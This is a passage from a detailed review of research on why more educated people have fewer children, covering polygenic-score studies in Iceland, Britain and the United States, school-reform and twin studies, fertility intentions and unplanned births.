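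Conley, Laidley and colleagues (2016), in *Assortative mating and differential fertility by phenotype and genotype*, studied how the link changed over time among 8,855 people from the same survey. The average number of children fell from 3.6 for people born in 1919 to 1.7 for those born in 1955. It fell most among highly educated people, so the gap in family size between them and less educated people widened. The link between family size and the education score stayed small and roughly constant. There was no sign that selection had sped up, although the widening gap alone would have suggested it. However, the score was noisy, so the study could have missed a modest change.

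### Iceland and the estimate of 0.3 IQ points

The Icelandic study is much larger, with DNA from 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975. Kong and most of the other researchers worked for deCODE genetics, whose genealogical database covers nearly everyone born in Iceland since 1910. They matched the DNA to those records. Women whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men had 0.054 fewer.

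Dividing these figures by the average number of children (2.84 for the women and 2.73 for the men) gives slopes of −0.030 and −0.020. Their average is an expected change of −0.025 standard deviations per generation, or roughly −0.009 per decade if a generation is about 29 years. High scorers also have their children later, so their variants pass into later generations more slowly. Kong and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated −0.010 per decade.

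DNA from people of very different ages provided a check on the result. Among those born from 1940 onwards, the average score fell by 0.012 per decade, which agrees with the calculation within the margin of error. This estimate excludes older people because high scorers live longer, so the survivors of an early generation score higher on average than the whole generation did.

The estimate for intelligence takes several more steps. Among 1,577 Icelanders who had taken an IQ test, each standard deviation of the education score went with 3.8 more IQ points. A fall of 0.010 standard deviations per decade therefore implies a loss of 0.038 points. Kong and colleagues then assumed that all the relevant genes together account for 30% of the variation in schooling, about eight times as much as their score does:

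0.038 × 30 ÷ 3.74 = 0.30 IQ points per decade.

They multiplied by the whole ratio because a complete score's links with family size and with IQ would each be stronger by a factor of the square root of eight. This is correct only if the missing variants relate to family size and IQ in the same way as the measured ones. There is some evidence that they do for family size. A weaker score, which explained 2.52% of the variation in schooling, gave a decline of 0.0085 per decade instead of 0.0104, almost exactly the difference expected from the square-root rule. There is less evidence that the assumption holds for IQ.

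Even if the figure is right, it describes what would happen if nothing else changed. A meta-analysis that Kong and colleagues cite found that measured IQ rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the estimated decline. Researchers call this rise the Flynn effect. Kong and colleagues could not measure it in Iceland because all their IQ tests took place within a few years of each other.

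### Intelligence, schooling or something else

The education score is only loosely correlated with intelligence, at about 0.25 (3.8 IQ points per standard deviation). If the score affected Icelandic women's family size only through IQ, each additional 15 IQ points would have to lower the number of children by 0.33 (0.084 ÷ 0.25), twice the figure for women in Wisconsin. Nobody has measured how family size varies with ability among Icelandic men, but in Sweden and Norway men with higher ability have more children. If Icelandic men are similar, ability cannot explain why those with high education scores have fewer.

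Schooling does not explain most of the link either. Among Icelandic women whose education was known to Kong and colleagues, each standard deviation increase in the education score was associated with 0.097 fewer children, or 0.071 fewer with schooling held constant. Among women who had left school after the compulsory ten years, the difference was 0.079. Men with more schooling had slightly more children, but men with higher education scores had fewer, and holding schooling constant slightly increased this difference, from 0.053 to 0.061 children. The Icelandic measure of schooling put everyone with a university education in one category, and a measure that rough would miss part of schooling's effect. Still, it is hard to see how a finer measure could reverse the result for men.

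Staying in school takes patience and a willingness to follow rules as well as ability, so a genetic score built to predict schooling will also include variants that affect those traits. Kong and colleagues suggest that their score partly reflects long-term planning and delayed gratification, but they did not measure either.

### Early births

In the Icelandic records, women with scores one standard deviation higher had their first child 0.59 years later, and men 0.44 years later. When Kong and colleagues compared mothers who had their first child at the same age, the score no longer predicted how many children they had.

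The researchers then recounted the children, leaving out those born before the parent reached a given age. High-scoring women had fewer children before 30, and after 30 they made up for the births they had delayed between 22 and 30 but not for having fewer before 22. Births to mothers aged 21 or younger were 18% of the total, and leaving them out eliminated the link between score and family size. For men, the corresponding age was 22. Preventing early births would not necessarily have made family sizes equal, because some women who start at 19 want large families and would have had them anyway.

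A genetic study of the Wisconsin sample also suggests that the timing of births matters. Woodley of Menie, Rindermann and colleagues (2019) found that a polygenic score for education and cognitive ability predicted family size only indirectly. People with higher scores had higher measured ability, and people with higher measured ability had fewer children because they started having them later. However, the study combined IQ and educational attainment into a single measure of ability, so it cannot show which of the two mattered. Retherford and Sewell had already found that schooling accounted for the whole effect of IQ in this sample.

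In an earlier analysis of young Americans, Woodley of Menie, Schwartz and Beaver traced the education score's effect on fertility through verbal IQ and again found no direct effect. They interpret this as a trade-off between having children and spending time in education. But many participants had not finished having children, so the result probably reflects delayed childbearing as much as smaller families.

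The Wisconsin results also differ between analyses. According to Meitern and Hõrak, Martin Fieder and Susanne Huber found that more schooling was associated with having fewer children among both men and women in Wisconsin, but that genetic variants for education were associated with smaller families only among men. In Iceland, the genetic link was stronger among women.

Age at first birth has its own genetic influences. In *Identification of 371 genetic variants for age at first sex and birth*, Mills, Tropf and colleagues used data on 542,901 people for first births and 387,338 for first sex. They linked the variants to externalising behaviour (acting on impulse and breaking rules). They also found that the heritability of age at first birth rose from 9% among women born in 1940 to 22% in a later generation. Genes change very little in so short a time, so the increase must come from changes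 in society. Personal inclinations may have had more influence on when women became mothers as contraception spread and the pressure to marry young weakened.

### Testing the cost theory in Britain

The largest study, by Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, used DNA from 409,629 people in UK Biobank, a British health study of volunteers. They calculated 33 polygenic scores for traits ranging from schooling to waist size, and estimated selection using the 348,595 people old enough to have finished having children. After they weighted the sample to resemble the British population, 23 of the scores had a clear relationship with family size.

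The slope for the education score was −0.030, about the same as in the United States and among Icelandic women. The slope for the cognitive ability score was only −0.014, but the two scores are hard to compare because they may differ in accuracy. The score for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had a slope of +0.026. In general, scores that predicted higher earnings or more schooling went with fewer children.

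This agrees with the cost theory, but also with any other theory in which educated people have fewer children. The cost theory also predicts that the link is strongest among people with low incomes, little education, no partner or an early first child. That prediction is a better test, and it held in Britain.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, looked for the same differences among 8,827 white members of the Health and Retirement Study. They counted how many of 68 scores had a stronger link with family size in the less advantaged group, as the theory predicts. If the groups did not differ, about 34 would show this pattern by chance.

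| Where the link should be stronger | Britain: typical difference | United States: scores out of 68 (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 595% | 49 (41–57) |
| Little education | 249% | 33 (20–46) |
| No partner | 281% | 43 (35–51) |
| Early first birth | Reversed among later starters | 42 (30–54) |

Only the American results for income and marriage are clearly above chance. Hugh-Jones described early results in *Work in progress on natural selection in the US*, a post on the blog Wyclif's Dust, and acknowledged in its subtitle that the data did not match the theory's predictions.

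The contrast between the countries is probably smaller than the table suggests. The British percentages compare the top and bottom categories of income and education, while the American ones compare two halves or two broad groups. The British figures also come only from scores that were statistically significant in the bottom category, which tends to exaggerate the difference. But Hugh-Jones and Edwards argue that differences as large as the British ones would have shown up even in their smaller American sample. They add that the theory is consistent with the American result if extra income loses its value more slowly in the United States. In the cost model, this means a different σ, but nobody has measured whether σ differs between the two countries.

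Comparing these groups is also an imperfect test of the theory, because both studies recorded people's incomes and partners long after most of their children were born. A widow of 65, for example, counts as having no partner even if she raised four children with her husband. Data on what people earned at 25, and who was looking after their children then, would be much more informative.

The most striking British result concerned age at first birth. Among the third of mothers who started youngest, a higher genetic score for education was associated with having fewer children, but among those who started later it was associated with having more. The basic version of the cost model predicts a weaker link among late starters, not a reversed one. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui could reproduce the reversal by assuming that each child takes money as well as time. That assumption is plausible, but they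 added it after seeing the result. Grouping mothers by age at first birth can also introduce collider bias, since women with high scores who have a baby at 18 are unusual.

They also estimated that schooling accounted for 25% of a typical score's link with family size and 38% of the education score's. Under the cost theory, earning power could account for a larger share, because the age at which someone left education is a crude measure of what they could earn. That is a reason to measure earnings better, but it isn't evidence that earnings explain the rest of the link.

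American evidence counts against another possible explanation, that welfare benefits encourage poorer people to have more children. Hugh-Jones and Edwards used how many siblings each person had to estimate the pattern in the previous generation, which had its children before the large welfare programmes of the 1960s. Scores that predicted more schooling already tended to go with smaller families. The pattern was weaker than in the next generation, but this method misses people who had no children.

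Education is not the only trait under selection. Hugh-Jones and Edwards corrected their estimates for the noise in each score and found that selection against good self-rated health was at least as strong as selection against education or cognitive performance. For cognitive performance, they estimated a genetic change of −0.055 standard deviations per generation. Assuming a heritability of 0.51, they multiplied this by the square root of 0.51 to get the effect on test scores:

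−0.055 × 0.71 × 15 = −0.6 IQ points per generation.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards call this estimate a guess. It is close to the 0.8 points that Meisenberg calculated from Americans' test scores, and somewhat below the Icelandic figure of about 0.9 points every 30 years. They also note that in the late twentieth century education, IQ and life expectancy rose and smoking fell, the opposite of what the genetic estimates would suggest.

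### People missing from the samples

People who volunteer for a health study tend to be healthier and better educated than average. When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui weighted their sample to correct for this, the slopes grew by 48% on average, and by 62% for the education score. A simpler correction, using only age and qualifications, increased the education slope by 24%. The direction of the result was the same with or without weighting.

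Death also removes people from these samples. Beauchamp excluded Americans born between 1924 and 1930 because only 69% of the women and 60% of the men had survived to 2008, the last year in which the survey collected DNA. Women of that generation with more schooling had fewer children overall, but the relationship was slightly positive among those who gave DNA.

Nearly all the estimates describe people of European ancestry. The studies that supply the weights also sampled mostly this group, and the resulting scores predict less well in other populations. Hugh-Jones and Edwards also examined 2,319 Black Americans and found that scores that correlated with more schooling again tended to correlate with fewer children. Each additional year of schooling was associated with a drop in family size of 5.4% of the average among Black respondents and 3.0% among white respondents. But they could not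 tell whether selection was also stronger among Black respondents, because that sample was smaller and its scores were less accurate.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

People with high education scores also tend to have highly educated parents, who pass on their variants and may also raise their children to stay in school longer and become parents later. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* describes a further problem, which arises because educated people tend to marry each other. Children who inherit education-related variants from one parent are therefore more likely to inherit others from the other parent. This makes each variant's effect look larger than it is, because the estimate includes some of the effect of the others. In Conley and colleagues' sample, the correlation between husbands' and wives' education scores was 0.13.

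Comparing siblings avoids most of this, because each child receives a random half of each parent's variants. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui did this for 31,169 people from 17,161 families, using 29 scores together. The links with family size mostly kept the same direction but were about 70% smaller, and none was statistically significant on its own after they corrected for the number of tests. If the slope for the education score shrank by the typical amount, it would fall from −0.030 to about −0.009.

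This weakens the claim that the variants themselves make people have fewer children. It doesn't undermine the estimates of genetic change, because variants become rarer if their carriers have fewer children for any reason. It also casts doubt on the Icelandic figure of 0.3 IQ points. Some of the 3.8 points associated with each standard deviation of the score may come from growing up in an educated home, in which case changes in the variants would alter test scores by less than the calculation assumes.

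When Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also held education constant among the siblings, most of the links barely changed. In the whole sample, by contrast, schooling accounted for about a quarter of the typical link. But they had only three categories of education for the siblings, and the links were already so weak that a reduction of that size could easily have gone undetected.

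## Whether more schooling causes women to have fewer children

If more schooling causes women to have fewer children, ability could lower fertility by keeping able women in education longer, without changing how many children anyone wants. Otherwise, educated women must have smaller families because of something that came before their schooling, such as ability, foresight, upbringing or a weaker wish for children.

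Researchers have tested whether more schooling causes women to have fewer children in two main ways. Some compare women whom a new law kept in school longer with women born slightly too early to be affected. Others compare twin sisters with different amounts of schooling.

### Either side of a cut-off

When a government raises the school-leaving age, girls born just before the cut-off date can leave school earlier than girls born just after it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the later-born group has fewer children, the extra schooling is the likely reason. Many girls would have stayed in school anyway, so researchers divide the difference in the average number of children by the difference in average years of schooling to estimate the effect of one extra year. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate.

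Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and its municipalities made the change at different times between 1960 and 1972. Monstad, Propper and Salvanes (2008), in *Education and Fertility*, followed 290,604 women born between 1947 and 1958 until the youngest were 44. They could separate the effect of the reform from national trends because women born in the same year went through different school systems depending on their municipality.

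The reform added only 0.116 years to average schooling, since most girls already stayed for more than nine years. It lowered the average number of children by about 0.001, so the effect of a full year is

−0.001 ÷ 0.116 = −0.009 children.

Dividing by such a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 95% margin of error runs from 0.18 fewer children to 0.16 more.

The calculation assumes that the reform affected births only through a woman's own schooling, which is unlikely to be quite true. Norway standardised the curriculum at the same time, which probably improved the schools. Amin and Behrman (2011), in *Do More-Schooled Women have Fewer Children and Delay Childbearing?*, also point out that such laws give more schooling to the men these women might marry. The estimates therefore describe the effect of a whole generation staying at school for longer, which may differ from the effect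 of one girl doing so.

### Later first births

In most of these studies, more schooling delayed motherhood. In Norway, each additional year lowered the probability of a first birth before age 20 by 8 percentage points (standard error 4). About 17% of the women had a child that young. The reform added much less than a year of schooling on average, so it reduced teenage motherhood by about one percentage point. Amin and Behrman cite similar results, in which laws that kept girls at school until 16 reduced teenage births by 3.5% in Norway and 4.7% in the United States.

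Part of the reason could be that girls who spend the day in class have less opportunity to become mothers, which economists call the incarceration effect. If this were the only reason, the postponed births should occur soon after the girls leave school. Monstad and colleagues found no such rebound before age 20. Most of the postponed births seem to have come in the women's twenties, and a few after 35.

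Raising the school leaving age changes both how much girls learn and how old they are when they finish. Rules about when children start school help to separate these two effects. In Norway, children born just after the cut-off date start school almost a year older than those born just before it, and so finish at an older age even if they take the same courses. In *School Starting Age, Fertility, and Family Formation*, Beck, Hart and Flatø (2024) found that women born just after the date had their first child 2.9 months later than women born just before it. For men, the difference was 4.0 months. Starting school later did not change how many children women or men had in the end.

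American entry dates have a different effect, because a girl who starts a year late and leaves as soon as the law allows has completed less schooling but leaves at the same age as others who do so. *The Effect of Female Education on Fertility and Infant Health* (McCrary and Royer, 2011) used birth certificates from California and Texas and found generally small effects on fertility, though possibly larger ones for some groups. Because of its reliance on birth certificates, and because an earlier version covered mothers aged 23 or younger, the study is a poor guide to completed fertility. Together with the Norwegian result, it suggests that when women have children depends more on the age at which they leave education than on how much they have learned, but the two countries differ in too many ways for this to be certain.

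### The final number of children

More schooling can delay a woman's first child without reducing the number of children she has. Italian women kept in school by a 1963 reform had their first child later than earlier cohorts but had caught up by age 26, according to Monstad and colleagues' account of the study. In Norway, the estimated effect of schooling on the number of children women ultimately had was close to zero. The estimated effect on childlessness was also close to zero, at 1.1 percentage points per year of schooling (standard error 1.8).

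The Norwegian reform study's margin of error rules out an effect as large as the association among Wisconsin women (0.24 fewer children per year of education), but not a small effect. Among Norwegian women, each additional year of schooling was associated with only 0.013 fewer children, and the study was too imprecise to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

West Germany seems to be different. Its states raised compulsory schooling from eight years to nine at different times, mostly between 1958 and 1969. Cygan-Rehm and Maeder (2012), in *The Effect of Education on Fertility*, estimated that each additional year reduced family size by 0.17 children and made women 5 percentage points more likely to remain childless. These estimates depend heavily on the choice to use women born within five years of the first cohort that had to stay longer.

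| Women included | Number of women | Children per additional year (95% margin of error) | Childlessness (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 years of the cut-off | 13,897 | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.07) | +4.7 |
| Within 5 years | 17,428 | −0.17 (−0.27 to −0.07) | +5.1 |
| Within 6 years | 21,053 | −0.14 (−0.25 to −0.04) | +5.1 |
| Within 7 years | 24,620 | −0.07 (−0.18 to +0.04) | +5.0 |
| All born 1938–59 | 38,310 | −0.02 (−0.13 to +0.09) | +1.1 |

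A narrow range of birth years makes it less likely that some other change affected only one of the groups, a good reason to prefer the first rows. But if the model has captured the other trends correctly, the estimate should not shrink towards zero as more women enter the comparison. The survey also did not record how long the women had been at school, so Cygan-Rehm and Maeder assigned eight or nine years to those who had attended the lowest type of school, according to their state and year of birth. When they instead used the year in which women said they had graduated, the estimate for the full sample became −0.49 or −0.91, depending on how they allowed for trends.

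In the published version of the study, Cygan-Rehm and Maeder report that German women put off their first birth and never caught up. They attribute this to the high opportunity cost of children in West Germany, where childcare was scarce and mothers lost a lot of pay. This is plausible, but the effect of schooling may not actually differ between Germany and Norway. The main estimates for the two countries are 0.16 children apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance given the uncertainty in both. Childcare was also scarce in Norway when these women were starting families. There were places for only 5 in every 100 children below school age in 1973, and for 21 in 1980.

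Results from other countries differ even in direction. In *Is Education Always Reducing Fertility?* (2016), Fort, Schneeweis and Winter-Ebmer used surveys of older people to study the English reform of 1947 and eight others in Austria, Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands. In England, each additional year of schooling lowered the number of children by about 0.3. On the Continent, it raised the number by 0.2 to 0.3 and reduced childlessness by 5 to 11 percentage points. Both effects on the number of children were statistically significant, but Fort and colleagues conclude only that schooling did not lower fertility on the Continent.

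The English figure is less reliable than the continental one. The law changed for the whole country at once, so researchers could only compare women born earlier with women born later, and anything else that altered family size for those generations could look like an effect of schooling. Fort and colleagues studied several continental countries, so they could compare women who were born in the same year but subject to different schooling laws.

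Opportunity cost does not explain well why extra schooling reduced family size in England but not in continental Europe. Fort and colleagues cite one study that found no gain in women's pay from the English reform, and another that found that reforms across Europe, including some of those they used, raised women's pay by 5–10% for each additional year of schooling. If higher wages had made children too costly, one would expect family size to fall on the continent rather than in England. A strong income effect could explain the continental result, but not the English one.

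Fort and colleagues suggest that marriage matters more. Extra schooling made women in continental Europe more likely to marry, perhaps because it made them more attractive partners, but it had no such effect in England.

Even studies of the same reform can reach conflicting results. Fort and colleagues describe two analyses of Britain's 1972 increase in the school leaving age. One found no effect on completed fertility, and the other found 0.27 more children for each additional year of schooling. For the United States, they cite a study by León that used changes in compulsory schooling laws and found 0.33 fewer children per additional year. Because the estimates disagree so much, none deserves much trust on its own, and it would be unwise to use them to explain national differences.

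The reforms show that the ordinary correlation between schooling and family size can be badly misleading. In continental Europe, women with more schooling had fewer children, but those whom the law kept in school longer did not. Fort and colleagues explain this by family orientation: if girls who look forward to having a family tend to leave school early, schooling and family size will be negatively related even if schooling has no effect. In that case, something that came before schooling explains the gap, but it need not be intelligence.

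### Twin sisters

A study of an education reform can measure only the effects of the schooling that the reform changed. Twins differ at every level of education, from leaving high school early to finishing a doctorate, so comparing them can cover the whole range. Identical twins also share their genes and usually their home, so if one has more schooling and fewer children than her sister, inherited ability and parental income can't explain the difference.

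Amin and Behrman studied 808 identical twins, all at least 40 years old, from a registry of births in Minnesota between 1936 and 1955. Among all the women, each additional year of schooling was associated with 0.14 fewer children. The difference was the same between twin sisters, so a woman with four more years of education than her twin had about 0.56 fewer children on average. The link should have been weaker between twins if genes or upbringing explained it.

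The link between schooling and childlessness fell by more than half when sisters were compared, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. For these women, schooling seems to have affected how many children mothers had more than whether women became mothers. The sister with more schooling also tended to have her first child in her late twenties instead of her early twenties.

The sample is small for this purpose because more than half of the pairs had identical schooling and can't be used to estimate its effect, which leaves fewer than about 200 pairs. Errors in the records also matter more in twin studies, because when two sisters differ by a year or less, a one-year mistake can create or hide the whole difference. Amin and Behrman checked for this by asking each twin about her sister's education, and their conclusions held.

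It is harder to know why one identical twin gets more schooling than the other. One sister might have left college because she was pregnant or getting married. Amin and Behrman had dates for births, marriages and the end of schooling, and found that such cases did not explain the result. But they could not use these dates to identify a woman who never applied to college because she planned to marry and start a family soon. Her plans would explain both her shorter education and her larger family. Age at first marriage accounted for the effect of schooling on the number of children, while the husband's education did not. This could be because studying delays marriage, or because women who want to marry young stop studying.

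The result may also apply only to Americans of that generation, since most of the difference in number of children between more and less educated Swedish women disappeared in comparisons between siblings.

### Poorer countries

Schooling might affect fertility more where many girls get little of it and families are large. Amin and Behrman summarise several studies of such places. Osili and Long (2008) compared regions and generations in Nigeria that a large school-building programme reached at different times, and found that women with more schooling had fewer births early in life. A similar programme in Indonesia also reduced early births, but did not change completed fertility. Among Arabs in Israel, who regained access to schools when military government ended, each additional year of schooling reduced completed fertility by 0.5 children.

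In a rare experiment in Kenya, researchers gave free school uniforms to randomly chosen pupils during the last three years of primary school, from 2003 to 2005. By the end of 2007, girls who received them were 8% less likely to have started having children. Because the choice was random, the uniforms very likely caused the difference, but it will take decades to learn how many children these girls eventually have.

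*Causal effects of education on sexual and reproductive health*, a 2019 systematic review of studies in low- and middle-income countries, found 19 papers on schooling and the number of births. Few of them followed all the women to the end of their childbearing years, so some of the reduction in births they report may reflect women having children later rather than having fewer.

*The evolution of birth-order-specific son preference and compulsory primary education* (2025) found no sign that compulsory primary schooling in Vietnam reduced the number of children women had. It compares ethnic minorities with the majority population before and after the law, using data on 693,960 women. The law added 0.14 years to minority women's schooling and made them 4 percentage points more likely to have at least one child. Among those with children, the number of children hardly changed (−0.01, standard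 error 0.02). However, minority women also became 5 percentage points less likely to finish secondary school. It is hard to see why a law on primary schooling would do that, so the two populations may have been diverging for other reasons.

New schools can also change family size by improving children's prospects. *Fertility Transitions Along the Extensive and Intensive Margins* (Aaronson, Lange and Mazumder, 2019) examines a large programme that built schools for Black children in the American South. Women whose children could attend the new schools became more likely to have a child but had smaller families overall, as expected if parents chose to invest more in each child. Women who had attended the schools themselves delayed their first and later births and found better jobs. A study that compares districts with and without new schools can easily confuse these two effects.

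### From the school-leaving age to university

An estimate based on a school reform applies only to the people whose schooling the reform changed. In Norway, these were girls who would otherwise have left after seven or eight years. A girl who was always going to study medicine would have completed nine years with or without the reform, so she did not affect the result.

Suppose a new law makes ten girls in a group of 100 stay in school for another year and has no effect on the other 90. If those ten have 20 children between them instead of 21, the estimated effect is 0.1 fewer children per year of schooling. The estimate would be the same whether university reduced the other women's families by one child each or not at all.

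The pupils who respond to such laws are also unusual. Using questions about childhood, Fort and colleagues found that on the Continent these pupils were 81% more likely than the average woman in the sample to have grown up with hardly any books and 57% more likely to have come from a large household. There is no reason to expect an extra year of school at 14 to have the same effect on how many children a woman has as a doctorate at 30. The extra year may help a girl from such a background find a steady job and a husband, whereas a doctorate takes up years in which a woman might otherwise have had children and prepares her for a career in which a break could be expensive.

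Studies of university education are rarer. *Fertility Effects of College Education* examines West German women who got a degree because colleges had expanded. College made them less likely to become mothers, but those who became mothers had slightly more children than mothers without a degree. The graduates kept delaying births after they finished studying, which suggests that the early stages of a career contributed to the delay too. These results fit the cost explanation better than the results of the school reforms do.

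China's expansion of higher education had the opposite effect. Chinese women with more schooling have fewer children on average, but *The Positive Effect of Women’s Education on Fertility in Low-Fertility China* (2022) finds that each additional year of schooling caused by the expansion raised the number of children a woman had by 0.14 and lowered childlessness by 3 percentage points. The paper suggests an explanation similar to the one for continental Europe. Women who want more children get less education, so a simple comparison of women with more and less schooling mistakenly attributes the effect of their wishes to education. If both studies are right, the effect on family size varies even for university education.

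### Being a student and having a degree

Education could affect family size because students rarely have children, or because graduates live differently after they finish. Only the first effect necessarily ends when a woman finishes studying. Most studies record a woman's highest qualification and so cannot separate the two effects. Norwegian registers also show who is studying in any given year. Monstad and colleagues describe an analysis by Lappegård and Rønsen in which women were clearly less likely to become mothers while they were students. This accounted for most of the delay in motherhood among women with long educations.

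Beck, Hellstrand and Myrskylä (2024), in *More Education and Fewer Children?*, used these registers to ask how much the growth of education had contributed to falling birth rates. They divided people born between 1964 and 2002 into six groups by level of education (primary, secondary or higher) and whether they were still studying. For each age, they estimated how likely people were to change groups and how likely those in each group were to have a child. They could then calculate what would have happened if education had expanded but birth rates within each group had stayed the same.

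In a hypothetical population where half of women are graduates, who average 1.8 children, and the rest average 2.0, the overall average is 1.90. If the share of graduates rises to 70% and nothing else changes, the average falls to 1.86. Any further fall must come from graduates, non-graduates or both having fewer children.

Norwegian women born in 1964 had 2.11 children on average, and those born in 1974 had 2.01. Rising education explains part of this fall. Beck and colleagues forecast a further fall to 1.76 for women born in 1988, and attribute all of it to lower birth rates among women with the same level of education. Birth rates fell most among the less educated. Among men, rising education did not contribute to the fall at any point.

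Over the same period, the share of women who at age 20 had finished secondary school and were in further education rose from 20% of those born in 1964 to 47% of those born in 1988. If being a student permanently reduced family size, such a large rise should have had a clear effect. These calculations make it unlikely that longer study is the main reason Norwegians now have fewer children. They do not prove that education has no effect, because they take the birth rates in each group as given without explaining them.

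### Applicants who narrowly miss a place

The evidence that schooling affects when women have children is much stronger than the evidence that it affects how many they have. Keeping girls in school usually prevents some teenage births, but in rich countries many of these women have those children later. Among women who leave school near the minimum age, studies do not consistently find that more schooling reduces the number of children they eventually have, so whatever made early leavers leave probably explains much of why they have larger families. At higher levels of education, the studies of American twins and German graduates suggest that education itself can lead some women to have fewer children or none, though the Chinese study suggests that it does not always do so.

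University admissions could provide a better test. Where a course admits everyone above a certain mark, women who score just above it and women who score just below it are almost equally able, and all of them wanted to study. Researchers could link their applications to birth records and compare how many children the two groups had by age 45. If the women who were admitted had fewer, university would be the likely cause. If both groups had the same number, the smaller families of graduates would have to result from differences that existed before university.

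The test would work only if many of the rejected applicants never went to university, since those who reapplied a year later would differ little from those admitted the first time. It would need to include men, because a degree might raise their fertility. It would also need ability scores from the applicants' childhood, before their schooling diverged. Researchers could then see whether people with higher scores still had fewer children than others admitted to the same course.

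## Whether better planners want smaller families or start too late

People who go on to university may already plan further ahead than others, which could lower their fertility in three ways. They may want fewer children. They may want as many as everyone else but have fewer unplanned births. Or they may want as many but put off having children until they can no longer have that many.

### How many children people want

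In 1979, NLSY79 interviewers asked participants, then aged 14 to 21, how many children they wanted. *Education Differences in Intended and Unintended Fertility* (Musick, England and colleagues, 2007) compared the women's answers with how much education they later completed. Future college graduates did not start out wanting smaller families. White women who later graduated from college had wanted 2.61 children on average, compared with 2.40 among those who never finished high school. Among Black women, the averages were 2.68 and 2.02. The most common answer in every group was two.

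European surveys show no consistent link between women's education and the size of family they intend to have. *On the positive correlation between education and fertility intentions in Europe* (Testa, 2014) used answers from 9,452 women aged 20 to 45 in 27 countries, and calculated intended family size by adding the children each woman already had to those she still intended to have. Women who had studied until at least age 20 intended smaller families than other women in 15 countries, larger families in seven and families of about the same size in five.

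The positive correlation in Testa's title is a narrower one. Among women of the same age with the same number of children so far, the more educated planned to have more in future. But this comparison favours educated women, because a childless graduate of 33 may simply be waiting until the usual age for graduates, while a childless woman of 33 who left school at 15 is unusual and may have reasons not to expect children.

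The best evidence that ability affects whether people want children comes from the British cohort born in 1958. Women who intended at 23 to stay childless had an average childhood IQ of 105.5, compared with 99.9 for those who intended to become mothers. For men the averages were 104.4 and 100.0. Kanazawa's regressions imply that about 7% of women with an IQ of 85 and 15% of women with an IQ of 115 wanted no children. For men the shares were about 8% and 14%. Holding education constant weakened these links only slightly. When Kanazawa also held earnings, religion and family background constant, the link among women was too weak to distinguish reliably from zero, and among men it nearly disappeared.

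Men and women with higher IQs were both more likely to want no children at 23, but only the women were more likely to be childless at 47. Wishes at 23 are therefore an unreliable guide to who stays childless, though they could still explain part of the difference in family size among women. Suppose that every woman who wanted no children at 23 had none, and that each would otherwise have had two. If 8 more women in every 100 were childless for this reason at an IQ of 115 than at 85, their average number of children would be 0.16 lower. The gap among Wisconsin women over the same IQ range was 0.32, so such wishes could explain at most about half of a gap that size.

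Such wishes can also depend on circumstances. In the British cohort, women who earned more at 23 were more likely to want no children, while men who earned more were less likely to. Women may have foreseen that having a child would set back their careers more than it would a man's. Alternatively, women who already wanted no children may have put more effort into their jobs and so earned more.

Asking people how many children they want also doesn't show how strongly they want them. Musick and colleagues cite survey evidence that less educated people are much more likely to say that life without children is meaningless. Two women may both want two children, but only one may be willing to forgo the second for a promotion. Education could therefore weaken people's desire for children without changing the number they say they want.

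Younger Americans may also want fewer children than the women who answered in 1979. About two in five childless American women in their twenties did not expect to have any children in 2022–2023, according to *Birth Expectations of Women Ages 20–49* (2026), a report from the US National Center for Health Statistics. Some of them may want children but doubt they will be able to have them.

### Unplanned births

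People who want the same number of children can end up with families of different sizes. Suppose that two groups of women all want two children and have had both by the age of 30. They then have 15 years in which to avoid a third. If the chance of an unplanned birth is 1% a year among careful women and 3% among less careful women, the shares who have a third child are

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14% and 1 − 0.97¹⁵ = 37%.

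If nobody has a fourth child, the more careful women average 2.14 children and the less careful women 2.37. Both groups wanted two, yet the gap of 0.23 is larger than the one associated with 15 IQ points among Wisconsin women. Starting early adds to the risk of an unplanned third child. If the less careful women already had two children by 25, they would have to avoid pregnancy for another 20 years, and 46% would have a third.

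Musick and colleagues used the 2004 round of the NLSY79 to measure how much such births mattered. They classed a birth as intended if the mother had wanted to become pregnant at the time or had not minded, mistimed if she had wanted a child later, and unwanted if she had wanted no more children.

| Women | Intended | Mistimed | Unwanted | All births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, did not finish high school | 1.38 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 2.06 |
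| White, college graduates | 1.34 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 1.61 |
| Black, did not finish high school | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.84 | 3.26 |
| Black, college graduates | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 1.47 |

Births that the mother had not intended at the time accounted for nearly all of the difference between the least and most educated white women, and for about three quarters of the difference among Black women. The two groups who had not finished high school were small (123 and 116 women), so their averages are approximate.

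Early births can cut schooling short, so Musick and colleagues repeated the analysis using each woman's predicted education. They based the prediction on her aptitude-test score, family background, expectations and schooling so far. White women likely to graduate had slightly more intended births than those likely to leave high school early, but only a third as many mistimed births and less than a sixth as many unwanted ones. Because the prediction used test scores, this result reflects ability as well as schooling.

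These findings fit poorly with the theory that lost earnings deter educated women from having children. That theory is mainly about intended births, and white women at every level of education had about the same number of those. Musick and colleagues also found that white women with higher wages had slightly more intended births, and that holding wages constant barely changed the education gap for either race. Using a woman's average past wage instead of her current one gave the same result. Lost earnings could still matter indirectly, since a woman who would lose more has a stronger reason to be careful about contraception.

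Udry's study of married white American women in the 1970s is one of the few to connect ability itself with contraception. Meisenberg reports that Udry attributed the smaller families of highly intelligent women to more effective use of reversible contraceptives such as the pill. Many of these women were still young, so effective contraception may only have delayed childbearing.

Hayford and Guzzo (2016), in *Fifty Years of Unintended Births*, combined ten American surveys and found that differences in unplanned births between education groups had stopped shrinking. Demographers had expected these differences to fade as modern contraception spread. In surveys from 2015 to 2019, mothers with a college degree described 84% of their recent births as on time, compared with just over half among less educated mothers, according to *Unintended Births*, an analysis by NCFMR, a family research centre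 in Ohio. Single women described 30% of their recent births as unwanted, compared with 5% among married women.

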